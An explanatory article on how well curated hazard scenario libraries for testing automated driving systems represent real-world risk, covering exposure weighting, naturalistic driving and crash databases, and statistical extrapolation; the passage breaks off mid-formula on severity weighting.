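# Do curated hazard scenario libraries represent real-world risk for autonomous systems?

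## What is a hazard scenario library, and what would it mean for it to represent real risk?

A hazard scenario library is a maintained collection of dangerous situations that developers and regulators use to test automated driving systems. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving while it is active, as in a robotaxi. Testers run the library's scenarios in a simulator or stage them on a closed track, and developers and regulators use the results to judge how the system will perform in real traffic. That judgement is sound only if they know how the library's scenarios relate to real traffic.

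One entry in a hazard scenario library might describe a car driving down a city street when a pedestrian steps into its path from behind a double-parked delivery van. This description in words is a functional scenario. A logical scenario fixes the layout and gives each remaining quantity a range, such as 20 to 50 km/h for the car's speed, 0.8 to 3 metres per second for the pedestrian's, and 5 to 40 metres for the distance at which the pedestrian comes into view. A concrete scenario gives each quantity a single value, such as 40 km/h, 1.5 metres per second and 18 metres, and only a concrete scenario can run as a test. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) uses these three levels, which come from the German PEGASUS project, to organise a British library called MUSICC. Each logical scenario in MUSICC consists of one file for the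 scene and another for the probabilities of the parameters, and the software generates concrete scenarios from the pair.

Concrete cases of the same functional scenario can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on their parameter values. At 40 km/h, ignoring any reaction delay, a car that detects the pedestrian 18 metres away can stop in time by braking at about 3.4 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary. At 5 metres it would have to brake at more than 12 metres per second squared, which tyres cannot achieve even on dry asphalt. The same car will therefore crash often in tests that mostly use distances from the bottom of the range, and hardly ever in tests that use distances from the top. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for cut-ins, where another car moves into the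 lane just ahead, by calculating the least braking that would avoid a collision. It sorts the concrete cases into five levels, from trivial to infeasible, and draws no tests from either extreme.

### Exposure, severity and the operational profile

Each ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer designed it to work. The double-parked van is inside the ODD of a city robotaxi but outside that of a motorway-only system.

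Scenarios within an ODD vary widely in exposure, which is how often they occur in real operation. Myers and Saigol express exposure either as a rate (once per hour of driving) or as a share of driving time (1%). Even a scenario with a low rate can occur often across a large fleet. Waymo's robotaxis cover millions of miles a week, and the company reports that at that scale, cases of pedestrians suddenly appearing from behind a parked car "happen regularly".

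Severity is how bad the outcome is. ISO 26262, a car-industry safety standard, grades it from S0 (cosmetic damage) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injury). It also rates controllability, roughly the chance that the people involved can still avert the harm. Safety experts have traditionally used judgement to rate severity, controllability and exposure (how likely the situation is to arise). In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, de Gelder (2022) proposes computing all three from driving data and simulation instead.

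The pass mark for a scenario depends directly on its exposure. In Myers and Saigol's scheme, a regulator first sets a tolerable rate of harm per hour for a functional scenario. Dividing that rate by the scenario's exposure gives the share of encounters that may end in harm. Suppose the regulator tolerates one fatal outcome in ten million hours and the van scenario occurs once in ten hours. The ADS may then fail fatally in at most one encounter in a million. If the true exposure is ten times higher, the pass mark should be ten times stricter.

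An operational profile, a term from software engineering, is the probability distribution over all the situations a system meets in use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes an ODD as an operational profile without the distribution. An ODD is therefore enough to decide which hazards belong in a library, but not how much weight each should get.

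### Why developers do not simply drive until safety is proved

Driving an ADS on ordinary roads samples from its operational profile automatically. The ADS encounters situations in their real proportions, so nobody has to list them or estimate how common they are. The obvious way to measure its risk is therefore to drive it and count the crashes.

The trouble is that the worst crashes are rare. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how much driving it would take. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let R be the probability of completing one mile without a death. If miles are independent, the probability of completing n miles in a row without one is R multiplied by itself n times. A car exactly as dangerous as the human average would have a good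 chance of a clean record over a short distance and a poor one over a long distance. The test has to be long enough that such a car would manage a clean record only 5% of the time. Writing C for the confidence level, here 95%:

$$C = 1 - R^n, \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, even if it killed nobody. If it caused one death, a similar calculation gives about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require enough driving to observe 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that an ADS is 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, would take 11 billion miles. More common harms require far fewer miles. With none reported, 3.9 million miles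 would be enough for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes.

Engineers have since raised objections to this calculation. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for system-safety specialists, regretted that the RAND report mentions neither of its predecessors from aerospace, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini, which are almost 25 years older. Another contributor to the thread accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars: 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. A larger fleet would indeed take less time, but this does not help a developer who wants the evidence before release, since those 100,000 cars would already be on public roads.

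By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than its human benchmark, but it publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant one. Waymo also pools the miles from many software and hardware releases, so they measure the service over its history, not the version now on the road. It uses other methods to decide whether a new release is ready.

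Simulated miles cost less than road miles, but the same statistics apply. Myers and Saigol consider a common situation in which the acceptable rate of severe outcomes is one in ten million tests. An ADS exactly at that limit would have a 37% chance of completing ten million simulated tests without a severe outcome, so such a result is weak evidence that a system meets the limit. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the tester needs about 30 million tests without a severe outcome. Most tests drawn in natural proportions are uninformative anyway, since a mature ADS will seldom fail on an empty road. Developers build libraries to focus on hazardous scenarios instead, but this gives up the natural proportions that made road mileage easy to interpret.

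### A formula for risk, and a small example

To get from library results back to risk, one has to put the proportions back in. Zhao and colleagues split the ODD into classes of scenario and apply the law of total probability:

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_i \, Op_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario, $Op_i$ is the exposure of class i as a share of all scenarios, and $\theta_i$ is the probability that the ADS fails in a scenario from that class. "Failure" can mean a crash, a death or a near miss, as long as it means the same throughout.

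Suppose an ODD has just three classes, with these invented figures:

| Class | Exposure | Failure probability within the class | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 98.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 per million |
| Cut-ins | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 per million |
| Pedestrian from behind a van | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10 per million |

The contributions add up to about 12 per million, or 1.2 in 100,000. The rarest class accounts for more than four fifths of it.

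Suppose a developer builds a library with equal thirds of each class, runs a very large number of tests and reports the raw failure rate. That rate is about 1 in 300, roughly 280 times the true risk. Every test is accurate, and the error comes entirely from the mix of classes. A second developer keeps the natural proportions but has never thought of pedestrians behind vans, so that library gives a risk of about 2 per million, roughly a sixth of the true risk.

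If the first developer knows the exposures, they can correct the estimate with the calculation in the table. More refined corrections for a skewed sample use the same idea. The second developer can't make this correction because they have no failure probability for the missing class to multiply by its exposure, and leaving that class out makes the car look safer than it is.

### Coverage and representativeness

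Coverage is how many of the relevant kinds of situation appear in the library at least once. Representativeness is how closely the library's proportions match those of real operation. The equal-thirds library has complete coverage but very poor representativeness. The library without pedestrians lacks the class that causes most of the risk, but it would score as nearly perfect on a distance measure that compares proportions, because its proportions differ from the road's by only one part in a thousand.

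De Gelder wants generated test scenarios both to be representative of real scenarios and to cover the variety found in traffic. Zhao and colleagues point out that a tester can reach 100% on a coverage criterion and still not know the residual risk, because the criterion measures only which parts of the scenario space the tests have reached. Coverage also depends on how someone chose to divide that space into classes. Speed and distance are continuous, so the boundaries between classes are partly arbitrary. If the class "pedestrian from behind a van" is wide enough, a single easy test at 40 metres would cover it.

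Proportions also matter within each class. The 1-in-100 failure probability in the table is an average over the speeds and distances at which pedestrians step out from behind vans in the real world. If the sample contains too many 5-metre cases, the figure will be too high, and multiplying it by the right exposure will not correct it. Myers and Saigol therefore let testers choose how many tests to run for each functional scenario, but require them to sample the concrete scenarios within it according to their real-world probabilities.

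### Finding faults and estimating risk

How much it matters that a library represents real risk depends on what the tests are for. Software engineers distinguish debug testing, which looks for defects to fix, from acceptance testing, which assesses whether the product is good enough to release. Acceptance testing depends on the operational profile, which debug testing typically ignores.

Liu and colleagues propose independent testing of self-driving cars that assesses competence in known scenarios separately from crash rate. Their Behavioral Competency Test, modelled on the human driving test, covers scenarios such as cut-ins and pedestrian crossings. It samples cases from across each scenario's parameter space, with more cases where the risk is higher. A car that passes every case is certified as competent in that scenario at a stated confidence level, but the test doesn't estimate its crash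 rate. A separate Driving Intelligence Test does that by running the car in simulated traffic modelled on human driving data. Dangerous manoeuvres are more frequent in the simulation than on real roads, and the crash rate calculation corrects for this. Liu and colleagues hold that predetermined scenarios alone are not enough to judge safety.

A skewed library can be much better at finding faults. With 3,000 tests, the equal-thirds library from the example includes 1,000 of the pedestrian and the van, which should produce about ten failures. A random draw from the road would contain about three such cases, with about a 3% chance of even one failure among them. But if the fault lies in ordinary driving, the random draw has nearly three times as many chances to hit it. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified case, with one faulty region inside one of n classes, an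 equal number of tests per class and a perfect repair. The library does better when the exposure of the faulty class is well below 1/n, and the random draw does better when it is well above. The better method therefore depends on exposures that the tester may not know.

The number of faults found is also a poor guide to safety. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", meaning that each caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of operation. A search that aims for coverage can find many such faults, and fixing them all may improve road safety less than fixing a few that would each cause a failure every five years.

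## What do libraries built from ordinary driving contain, and what do they miss?

The most direct way to find out how often each kind of scenario occurs is to record ordinary traffic and count. TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, does this with its StreetWise scenario database. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024) describes how to turn a recording into a test.

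### From recording to test case

A car with radar, cameras and satellite positioning drives on public roads. Its software turns the sensor signals into a list of objects, with each object's type and its position, speed and heading over time. StreetWise works from this list, which takes up about a hundredth of the storage space of the raw signals. A map supplies the lanes and speed limits, and meteorological records supply the weather.

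Detection algorithms then divide each road user's movement into activities, such as "decelerating" or "changing lane", and tag them. The software finds scenarios by searching for combinations of tags. In a cut-in, for example, a vehicle changes lane and, during the change, becomes the vehicle directly ahead. Scenarios may overlap, so the same few seconds can count as both a cut-in and a drive through a tunnel.

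Each scenario becomes a short list of parameter values, and TNO fits a joint probability distribution to the lists for each category. One common method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on every recorded case and averages them:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{N h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

Here N is the number of recorded cases, $x_i$ is the list of d parameter values for case i, K is the bell curve and h sets its width. Testers draw their cases from the fitted distribution. De Gelder points out that this gives more variety than the recordings alone, because the distribution also covers combinations of values that fall between the recorded ones.

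Some hazards on the road never reach the library. A car with only forward-facing sensors may not record a cyclist approaching from the side. StreetWise concentrates on a car's decisions rather than its perception, so its object list omits hazards such as low sun in the camera or a pedestrian whose coat matches the wall behind. The software also finds only scenario categories that have a search rule. In 2024 there were dozens of these categories, enough to cover most motorway scenarios but not to cover towns well. TNO checks that every moment of a recording belongs to at least one scenario, but this check can miss a hazard if the moment fits a broad category such as "vehicle ahead decelerating" and the dangerous part of it has no category.

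### A cut-in in numbers

Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos (2023), in *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, describe a cut-in with five parameters:

- the test car's own speed;
- the other car's speed relative to it;
- the other car's average sideways speed during the lane change;
- the gap between the cars when the other car starts to cross the lane marking;
- the time headway, which is that gap divided by the test car's speed.

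Sideways speed replaces lane-change duration. Where lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a vehicle moving sideways at 0.7 metres per second takes five seconds to change lanes.

TNO found 6,316 cut-ins in more than 110,000 km of European motorway driving, or about one every 17 km. In the Dutch part of the data, the most common headway was 0.65 seconds, which is 18 metres at 100 km/h. Drivers who moved into small gaps tended to move sideways more slowly, and the gap tended to close more slowly. Testers therefore need to sample these parameters from a joint distribution, because drawing each one separately would generate too many cases in which a slow car swerves abruptly into a tiny gap.

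Some libraries use fewer parameters and far more data. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) describes a cut-in by only the gap and the closing speed, and assumes that the other car holds its speed afterwards. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses the same two parameters with 414,770 cut-ins from a University of Michigan programme. It divides these into 3,420 combinations of gap and closing speed and keeps the 342 most critical as the library. With that much data, the exposure estimates should be good, but a library of this form cannot include a car that cuts in and then brakes, however much data it uses. De Gelder and colleagues suggest that this sequence may deserve its own category.

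Germany's PEGASUS project, where the functional, logical and concrete levels originated, also used recorded traffic to quantify motorway scenarios. The highD dataset, published by German researchers in 2018, consists of vehicle trajectories from drone video of German motorways. A drone films every vehicle on a stretch of road, so analysts can treat each one in turn as the car under test. But each vehicle is visible only while it crosses the frame, so the video cuts off any conflict that builds up over a longer distance. Drone recordings also cover only a few sites. An instrumented car can cover many, though it records only the traffic around it.

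### What counts as "reasonably foreseeable"

Regulators have given these distributions a legal role. A 2021 United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable", but it does not define "foreseeable" in numbers. In 2022, Nakamura and colleagues proposed defining it from traffic data, by fitting a distribution to a scenario's parameters and keeping the range that holds, for example, 99% of cases.

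The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) builds on that work. It defines a cut-in more narrowly than TNO does, requiring the other car to be slower than the test car and no more than 100 metres ahead, so the two organisations would report different exposures for the same road. The framework models the gap and the relative speed together but treats sideways speed as independent, whereas the TNO researchers found that sideways speed falls as the headway shrinks.

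At one cut-in every 17 km, a car would meet a case outside the 99% range about every 1,700 km. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 20,000 motorway kilometres a year, would meet more than 100,000 such cases annually. Some would be harmless, such as unusually wide gaps, but the smallest gaps and highest closing speeds also lie outside the range. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association bases its threshold on considerations such as "social acceptability" and excludes unforeseeable events from the evaluation, though it wants developers to collect the preventable ones and learn from them. It also leaves out situations where the danger has not yet developed, such as a lorry ahead whose load looks likely to fall, on the grounds that manufacturers compete on how well their systems anticipate danger.

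De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, set the threshold per hour of driving instead of as a percentage:

$$E[n]\,\bigl(1 - P(x \in \text{range})\bigr) = \epsilon$$

E[n] is the expected number of such scenarios per hour, and $\epsilon$ is the rate at which cases may fall outside the range. A common scenario therefore needs a range that covers a larger share of its cases than a rare one does. In the case study, 63 hours of driving contained 297 cut-ins, or 4.7 an hour. If one case may fall outside the range every 10 hours, the range must cover 97.9% of cut-ins, and the smallest foreseeable gap is 3.14 metres. If only one may fall outside every 100 hours, the range must cover 99.8%, and the smallest foreseeable gap is 0.90 metres.

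The second figure is much less reliable. Two in a thousand of 297 cut-ins is less than one, so the limit depends on the shape of the bell curves and not on any recorded case. De Gelder and Op den Camp estimate that a threshold of $\epsilon$ requires roughly $1/\epsilon$ hours of recording. A fleet that drives a million hours a year would need about a million hours of data to justify leaving out one case a year.

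### Why severe crashes are almost absent

Larger recordings extend that limit. One of the largest is the naturalistic driving study of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), which is a source for Wu's (2026) *Generation and Validation of Representative Pre-Crash Scenarios*. The study recorded everyday driving in more than 3,300 vehicles at six sites in the United States between 2010 and 2013. The equipment logged each vehicle's motion and filmed the driver and the road. Algorithms and human annotators then sorted the incidents by severity.

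The data contain plenty of routine car-following, many near-crashes and some minor collisions, but very few severe crashes. The study samples traffic in its natural proportions, so it is limited by the same rarity that Kalra and Paddock calculated for road testing. Instrumenting more cars captures more severe crashes only in proportion to the distance they cover, so Wu adds severe crashes from crash investigations.

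Researchers can also simulate traffic with driver models built from naturalistic data and let the simulation run until cars collide. Wu warns that these crashes may differ systematically from real ones in how the vehicles move and how severe the outcomes are. Many driver models describe normal driving, but in the last seconds before a real crash a driver may be distracted, react late or brake abruptly in surprise.

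### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating events more extreme than any in the data. The analyst picks a measure that rises as situations get worse, sets a high threshold, and keeps only the cases above it. For a wide class of distributions, the amount z by which a case exceeds the threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

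$$P(\text{excess} > z) = \left(1 + \frac{\gamma z}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

The scale $\beta$ sets how spread out the excesses are, and the shape $\gamma$ sets how fast the tail thins. The tail thins slowly when $\gamma$ is positive, follows an exponential curve when $\gamma$ is zero, and stops at a fixed maximum when $\gamma$ is negative.

An analyst can estimate the probability of a crash from near misses by using time to collision, the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which that distance is closing. Suppose this time drops below 1.5 seconds in one of every 100 cut-ins. In a crash it drops to zero, which is 1.5 seconds past the threshold. The analyst fits the curve to the near misses and reads off the probability of an excess that large. With illustrative values of 0.3 seconds for $\beta$ and −0.1 for $\gamma$, the estimate is about one crash in 100,000 cut-ins.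 With a $\gamma$ of 0 it is one in 15,000, and with −0.2 the curve gives a crash zero probability. A sample of near misses would have to be large to distinguish between those three values of $\gamma$.

The method also assumes that the cases are independent, that traffic conditions stay the same, and that the threshold is high enough for the approximation to hold.

De Gelder and Op den Camp applied the same model to manoeuvres instead of crashes, so it can be compared with kernel density estimation on the same 63 hours of data. They fitted the curve to the hardest-braking tenth of 1,300 scenarios in which the car ahead brakes. For the other two categories, they used the tenth in which the other vehicle was slowest relative to the test car.

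| Limit of the foreseeable range | Method | One case outside per 10 hours | One case outside per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest average braking by the car ahead | Kernel density | 3.01 m/s² | 5.41 m/s² |
| | Extreme value | 2.34 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |
| Lowest speed of a car cutting in, as a share of the test car's speed | Kernel density | 70% | 10% |
| | Extreme value | 81% | 42% |
| Lowest speed of a slower vehicle ahead, as a share of the test car's speed | Kernel density | 50% | 13% |
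| | Extreme value | 62% | 27% |

Part of the difference arises because the kernel method can limit several parameters at once, while the extreme value method here limits only one. Still, at one case per 100 hours, a car ahead that brakes at 5 metres per second squared is foreseeable by the first method and unforeseeable by the second, so whether a developer has to handle it could depend on the choice of method. De Gelder and Op den Camp see a theoretical justification for the extreme value curve that the bell curves lack, but the theory does not guarantee sensible results from a small sample. Their fit for cut-ins gave roughly 1.5% of the slowest tenth negative speeds, which would mean the cars were reversing into the lane, and they had to cut the curve off at zero.

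More data would reduce these errors, but it would not answer the objection that near misses and crashes may have different causes. In a near miss, somebody usually saw the danger and reacted just in time, whereas in many crashes the driver was looking elsewhere and never reacted. If the causes do differ, crashes are not simply the most extreme near misses, and a curve that fits the near misses perfectly could still give the wrong crash rate. Op den Camp and colleagues go further, claiming that no statistical analysis can turn measures such as time to collision into an estimate of an automated vehicle's remaining risk, but they do not argue the point in detail. The objection about causes is weaker where the same lapse, such as following too closely, produces both near misses and crashes. It is stronger for an ADS, because its failures may have causes that are absent from human near misses,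 such as software that mistakes a trailer for open road.

### Place, season, fleet and recording method

A library also reflects the conditions in which it was recorded. The 63 hours above came from one car on one 50 km route, which 20 experienced drivers each drove six times, by day and in good weather. Because the researchers prescribed the route, the data are not strictly naturalistic. The distributions may be accurate for that route on a dry day but wrong for it on an icy evening. SHRP2 covers a much wider range of drivers, but its traffic data are more than a decade old.

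Where the driving was recorded can matter too. Op den Camp and colleagues compared 2,195 cut-ins from about 35,000 km in the Netherlands with 161 from 2,500 km in Germany. Both countries had a little over six cut-ins per 100 km, but the most common headway was 0.65 seconds in the Netherlands and 0.85 seconds in Germany. That may reflect a real difference in driving habits, but the researchers consider 161 cases too few to tell.

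The recording method introduces further distortions. To save storage, some vehicles keep data only when a trigger such as hard braking occurs. These recordings contain many conflicts but omit the uneventful cases needed to calculate exposure. They also omit any danger the driver did not respond to.

### Pooling the databases

De Gelder and colleagues note that it is not unusual to encounter a new scenario even after millions of kilometres of driving. They think no single organisation could build a sufficiently complete library for an ODD that spans several European countries. Organisations can share scenarios more easily than raw recordings, because scenarios contain no confidential information about the test vehicle or the people around it.

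Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) explain in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that existing scenario databases mostly cover one region or country and that each has its own format. To address this, the European research project SUNRISE developed a common interface, called a federation layer, that lets a user search many databases at once while each stays with its owner. Its successor, SYNERGIES, is adding metrics for the coverage and representativeness of the scenarios a search returns, and a record of each search so that others can reconstruct it.

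Federation should help most with coverage, since one database may contain kinds of scenario that another lacks. The proportions are harder to get right. De Gelder and colleagues warn that simply merging sources gives inaccurate distributions, because the sources sample different traffic. Merging the Dutch and German cut-ins, for instance, would produce a set that is 93% Dutch, even if the car will be sold mainly in Germany. Weighting each country by the distance the fleet will drive there would correct the mix, but the German part of the curve would still depend on 161 cases.

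## What do libraries built from crash records contain, and what do they miss?

Crash records contain many more severe crashes than recordings of ordinary driving do. However, investigators arrive after the crash, so they have to work out how it began, and they study only crashes that meet their programme's entry rules.

### How the American typology sorts crashes

The standard American list of crash types comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) presents the first version, based on a national sample of 2004 police reports. The sample represents about 5.94 million crashes involving at least one car, van, SUV or light pickup, sorted into 37 pre-crash scenarios, including "other". A scenario describes how the vehicles were moving and what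 made the crash imminent.

Each crash is assigned to the first type it fits on an ordered list. The list begins with causes such as vehicle failure, loss of control and running a red light, followed by types defined by the vehicles' movements. A driver who skids at high speed into the car ahead therefore counts under loss of control. This order suits designers of crash-avoidance systems, because a system that prevents the skid helps regardless of what the car would have hit. It also ensures that each crash counts only once, so its prevention can't be credited to two systems.

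Some crash types still overlap, such as "lead vehicle stopped" and "lead vehicle decelerating". In about half of the two-vehicle crashes classed as "lead vehicle stopped", the car in front had just braked to a halt.

*Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) revised the list to 36 scenarios in nine groups: control loss, road departure, animal, pedestrian, cyclist, lane change, opposite direction, rear-end and crossing paths. The groups cover 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported crashes, leaving out roughly 600,000 crashes a year. The main change was to the junction scenarios, according to *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which uses the revised list to classify California's reports of automated-vehicle crashes.

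### Frequency and harm give different rankings

Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa ranked the scenarios by number of crashes, by economic cost and by "functional years lost", which adds the years of life lost to deaths and the years of capacity lost to injuries. A death counts as 42.7 years and a minor injury as 0.07. These are some of the leading types:

| Pre-crash scenario (2004 data) | Share of crashes | Share of economic cost | Share of functional years lost |
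|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 16.4% | 12.8% | 8.7% |
| Control loss without prior vehicle action | 8.9% | 13.2% | 17.3% |
| Vehicle turning at a junction without signals | 7.3% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| Lead vehicle decelerating | 7.2% | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Vehicle changing lanes, same direction | 5.7% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Road edge departure without prior manoeuvre | 5.6% | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Animal, without prior manoeuvre | 5.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
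| Straight crossing paths at a junction without signals | 4.4% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| Opposite direction, without manoeuvre | 2.1% | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Pedestrian, without prior manoeuvre | 0.7% | 3.4% | 5.2% |

The average pedestrian crash in the last row led to the loss of about 3.7 functional years, roughly 15 times as many as a crash into a stopped car. The harm figures are less certain than the counts. Police officers grade injuries at the roadside without medical training, and Najm and colleagues converted those grades to a medical scale using a table based on 1982–1986 data. They also estimated deaths from the sample, because the national register of fatal crashes lacked the variables needed to identify the scenarios.

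Test designers use the rankings to choose which crash problems to address. They then use each scenario's statistics, such as speed limit, light, weather and road surface, to set up track tests and decide what the sensors must detect. *Pre-Crash Scenario Framework for Crash Avoidance Systems Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications* (Najm, Toma and Harding) ranks scenarios by harm to choose safety functions for cars that exchange radio messages.

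A short list of top-ranked scenarios can leave out a lot. Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa named seven dominant scenarios that together account for 52% of crashes and 58% of functional years lost, but none involves a pedestrian. Even the full typology has only two pedestrian scenarios. They differ in whether the vehicle was making a manoeuvre such as a turn, so a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van falls into the same class as one who crosses an empty road in plain view.

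### Crash shares are not exposures

A scenario's share of crashes depends on both how often it occurs and how often drivers fail in it. In the notation of the risk formula, the share of class i is

$$s_i = \frac{\theta_i^{H}\,Op_i}{\sum_j \theta_j^{H}\,Op_j}$$

where $\theta_i^{H}$ is the probability that a human driver crashes in a scenario from that class and $Op_i$ is its exposure. This makes crash records good at revealing rare but dangerous classes. In the invented three-class example, pedestrians behind vans would dominate a crash database despite being the rarest class.

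Separating how often a condition occurs from how dangerous it is requires exposure data from outside the crash records. For example, 16% of the crashes in the 2004 sample happened in bad weather, but in a field test with 66 drivers, only about 10% of the distance was driven in bad weather. This suggests a higher crash rate per mile in bad weather, though Najm and colleagues caution that this is only a simple comparison of percentages.

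The failure probabilities also describe human drivers, so crash records, like near misses, would contain few of the failures peculiar to an automated driving system, such as misreading a police officer's hand signals. General Motors anticipated part of this problem in its earlier list of 44 crash types, which Najm and colleagues drew on. The list had an entry for crashes that might not have happened without a new safety technology, but records from before the technology existed could not contain any such crashes.

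### Which crashes reach the records

Four databases supply much of the evidence. Three are American: the Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS), the Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS) and the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS). CRSS replaced the General Estimates System, the source of the 2004 sample. The fourth, the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), sends investigators to crash scenes.

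| Database | Crashes it includes | Crashes it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FARS | All crashes on US public roads in which someone dies within 30 days | Everything non-fatal |
| CRSS | A national sample of police-reported crashes of all severities | Crashes that police do not record |
| CISS | A national sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing | Crashes after which every vehicle could drive away |
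| GIDAS | Police-reported injury crashes in several regions of Germany | Crashes without injury |

A database's rules for which crashes to include strongly affect the mix of crashes in a library built from it. In Swanson and colleagues' figures, only about one police-reported crash in 200 is fatal, so a library built from FARS, which covers only fatal crashes, leaves out almost all police-reported crashes. Low-severity crashes matter even to a developer who cares only about deaths, because a small change in speed or timing can turn a minor crash into a serious one.

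Many crashes are never reported to the police. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2010* (Blincoe et al., 2015) estimates that about 60% of American crashes with only property damage and about 24% of those with injuries go unreported. If so, police records contain about 40% of damage-only crashes and 76% of injury crashes, so they overstate the ratio of injury crashes to damage-only crashes almost twofold. They probably miss the most cases in scenarios that usually cause only minor damage, such as reversing into a parked car.

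FARS and CRSS also omit crashes off public roads, such as those in private driveways and car parks. NHTSA's *Non-Traffic Surveillance* (2018) reports that crashes off public roads killed 2,125 people and injured 95,000 in 2015. Pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the vehicles made up 39% of the dead. A library for robotaxis that pick up passengers in car parks needs to include scenarios from these places.

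Reporting rules also vary between countries. In *Ozone*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) map crash records from the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Hong Kong, and warn that the counts are not comparable.

### The last five seconds

A police report contains facts such as the type of junction and the point of impact, but a simulator needs the position and speed of every vehicle over time. Police reports are also incomplete. In the 2004 sample, driver distraction was recorded as "unknown" for 42% of drivers, and any attempt to brake or steer away was recorded as "unknown" for 65% of vehicles.

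Many cars have an event data recorder, which stores the car's speed for about five seconds before a crash. It doesn't store the gap to the other car, so recovering how two cars moved towards each other is much easier with recordings from both. Wu found recordings from both cars for only 113 of 1,125 rear-end crashes in CISS. Only 0.4% of the recordings have five or more readings per second. With one reading per second, a car braking hard (8 m/s²) slows by 29 km/h between readings.

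An extension of GIDAS, the Pre-Crash Matrix (GIDAS-PCM), gives the movements of up to two road users in the last five seconds before a crash. Analysts reconstruct these movements from physical evidence, expert judgement and simulation. Suppose the evidence fixes a car's speed at impact but does not show when the driver began to brake. An analyst who assumes one second of braking at 6 metres per second squared will give the car an initial speed 22 km/h higher than one who assumes no braking. Both versions end in the same impact, but an ADS tested in them would face different problems. Wu warns that reconstructed scenarios may depend more on the software and its assumptions than on the real crash, and uses only the quantities that analysts can reconstruct robustly, such as each vehicle's hardest braking.

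### Combining three sources into one library

Wu's thesis combines SHRP2, CISS and GIDAS-PCM to generate rear-end crashes ranging from a light touch to a fatal impact. SHRP2 supplies minor crashes that nobody reported, while CISS and GIDAS-PCM supply the severe ones. Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) give the details in *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*.

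The method first reduces every crash to the same 12 parameters. Six describe the speed of the car in front as up to three periods of constant acceleration, four describe the following driver, and the last two are the following car's starting speed and its distance from the car in front. Earlier models usually assumed that the car in front had a single constant acceleration or deceleration, but in many of the recorded crashes it held a steady speed or stood still for up to five seconds before impact.

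The driver model has one part for ordinary car-following and another for emergency braking. In the emergency part, the driver brakes in response to how fast the car ahead grows in their view, and registers less of this growth while looking away from the road. Wu and colleagues took the parameters for this part from a fit to just 13 SHRP2 events. They also added a crash pattern that normal driver models lack, in which both cars are stopped and the rear one accelerates into the front one. It accounts for about 9% of crashes in the weighted data.

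The next step is to correct the mix of severities. The usual method divides crashes into bands and gives each crash in band b the weight

$$w_b = \frac{N_b}{n_b}$$

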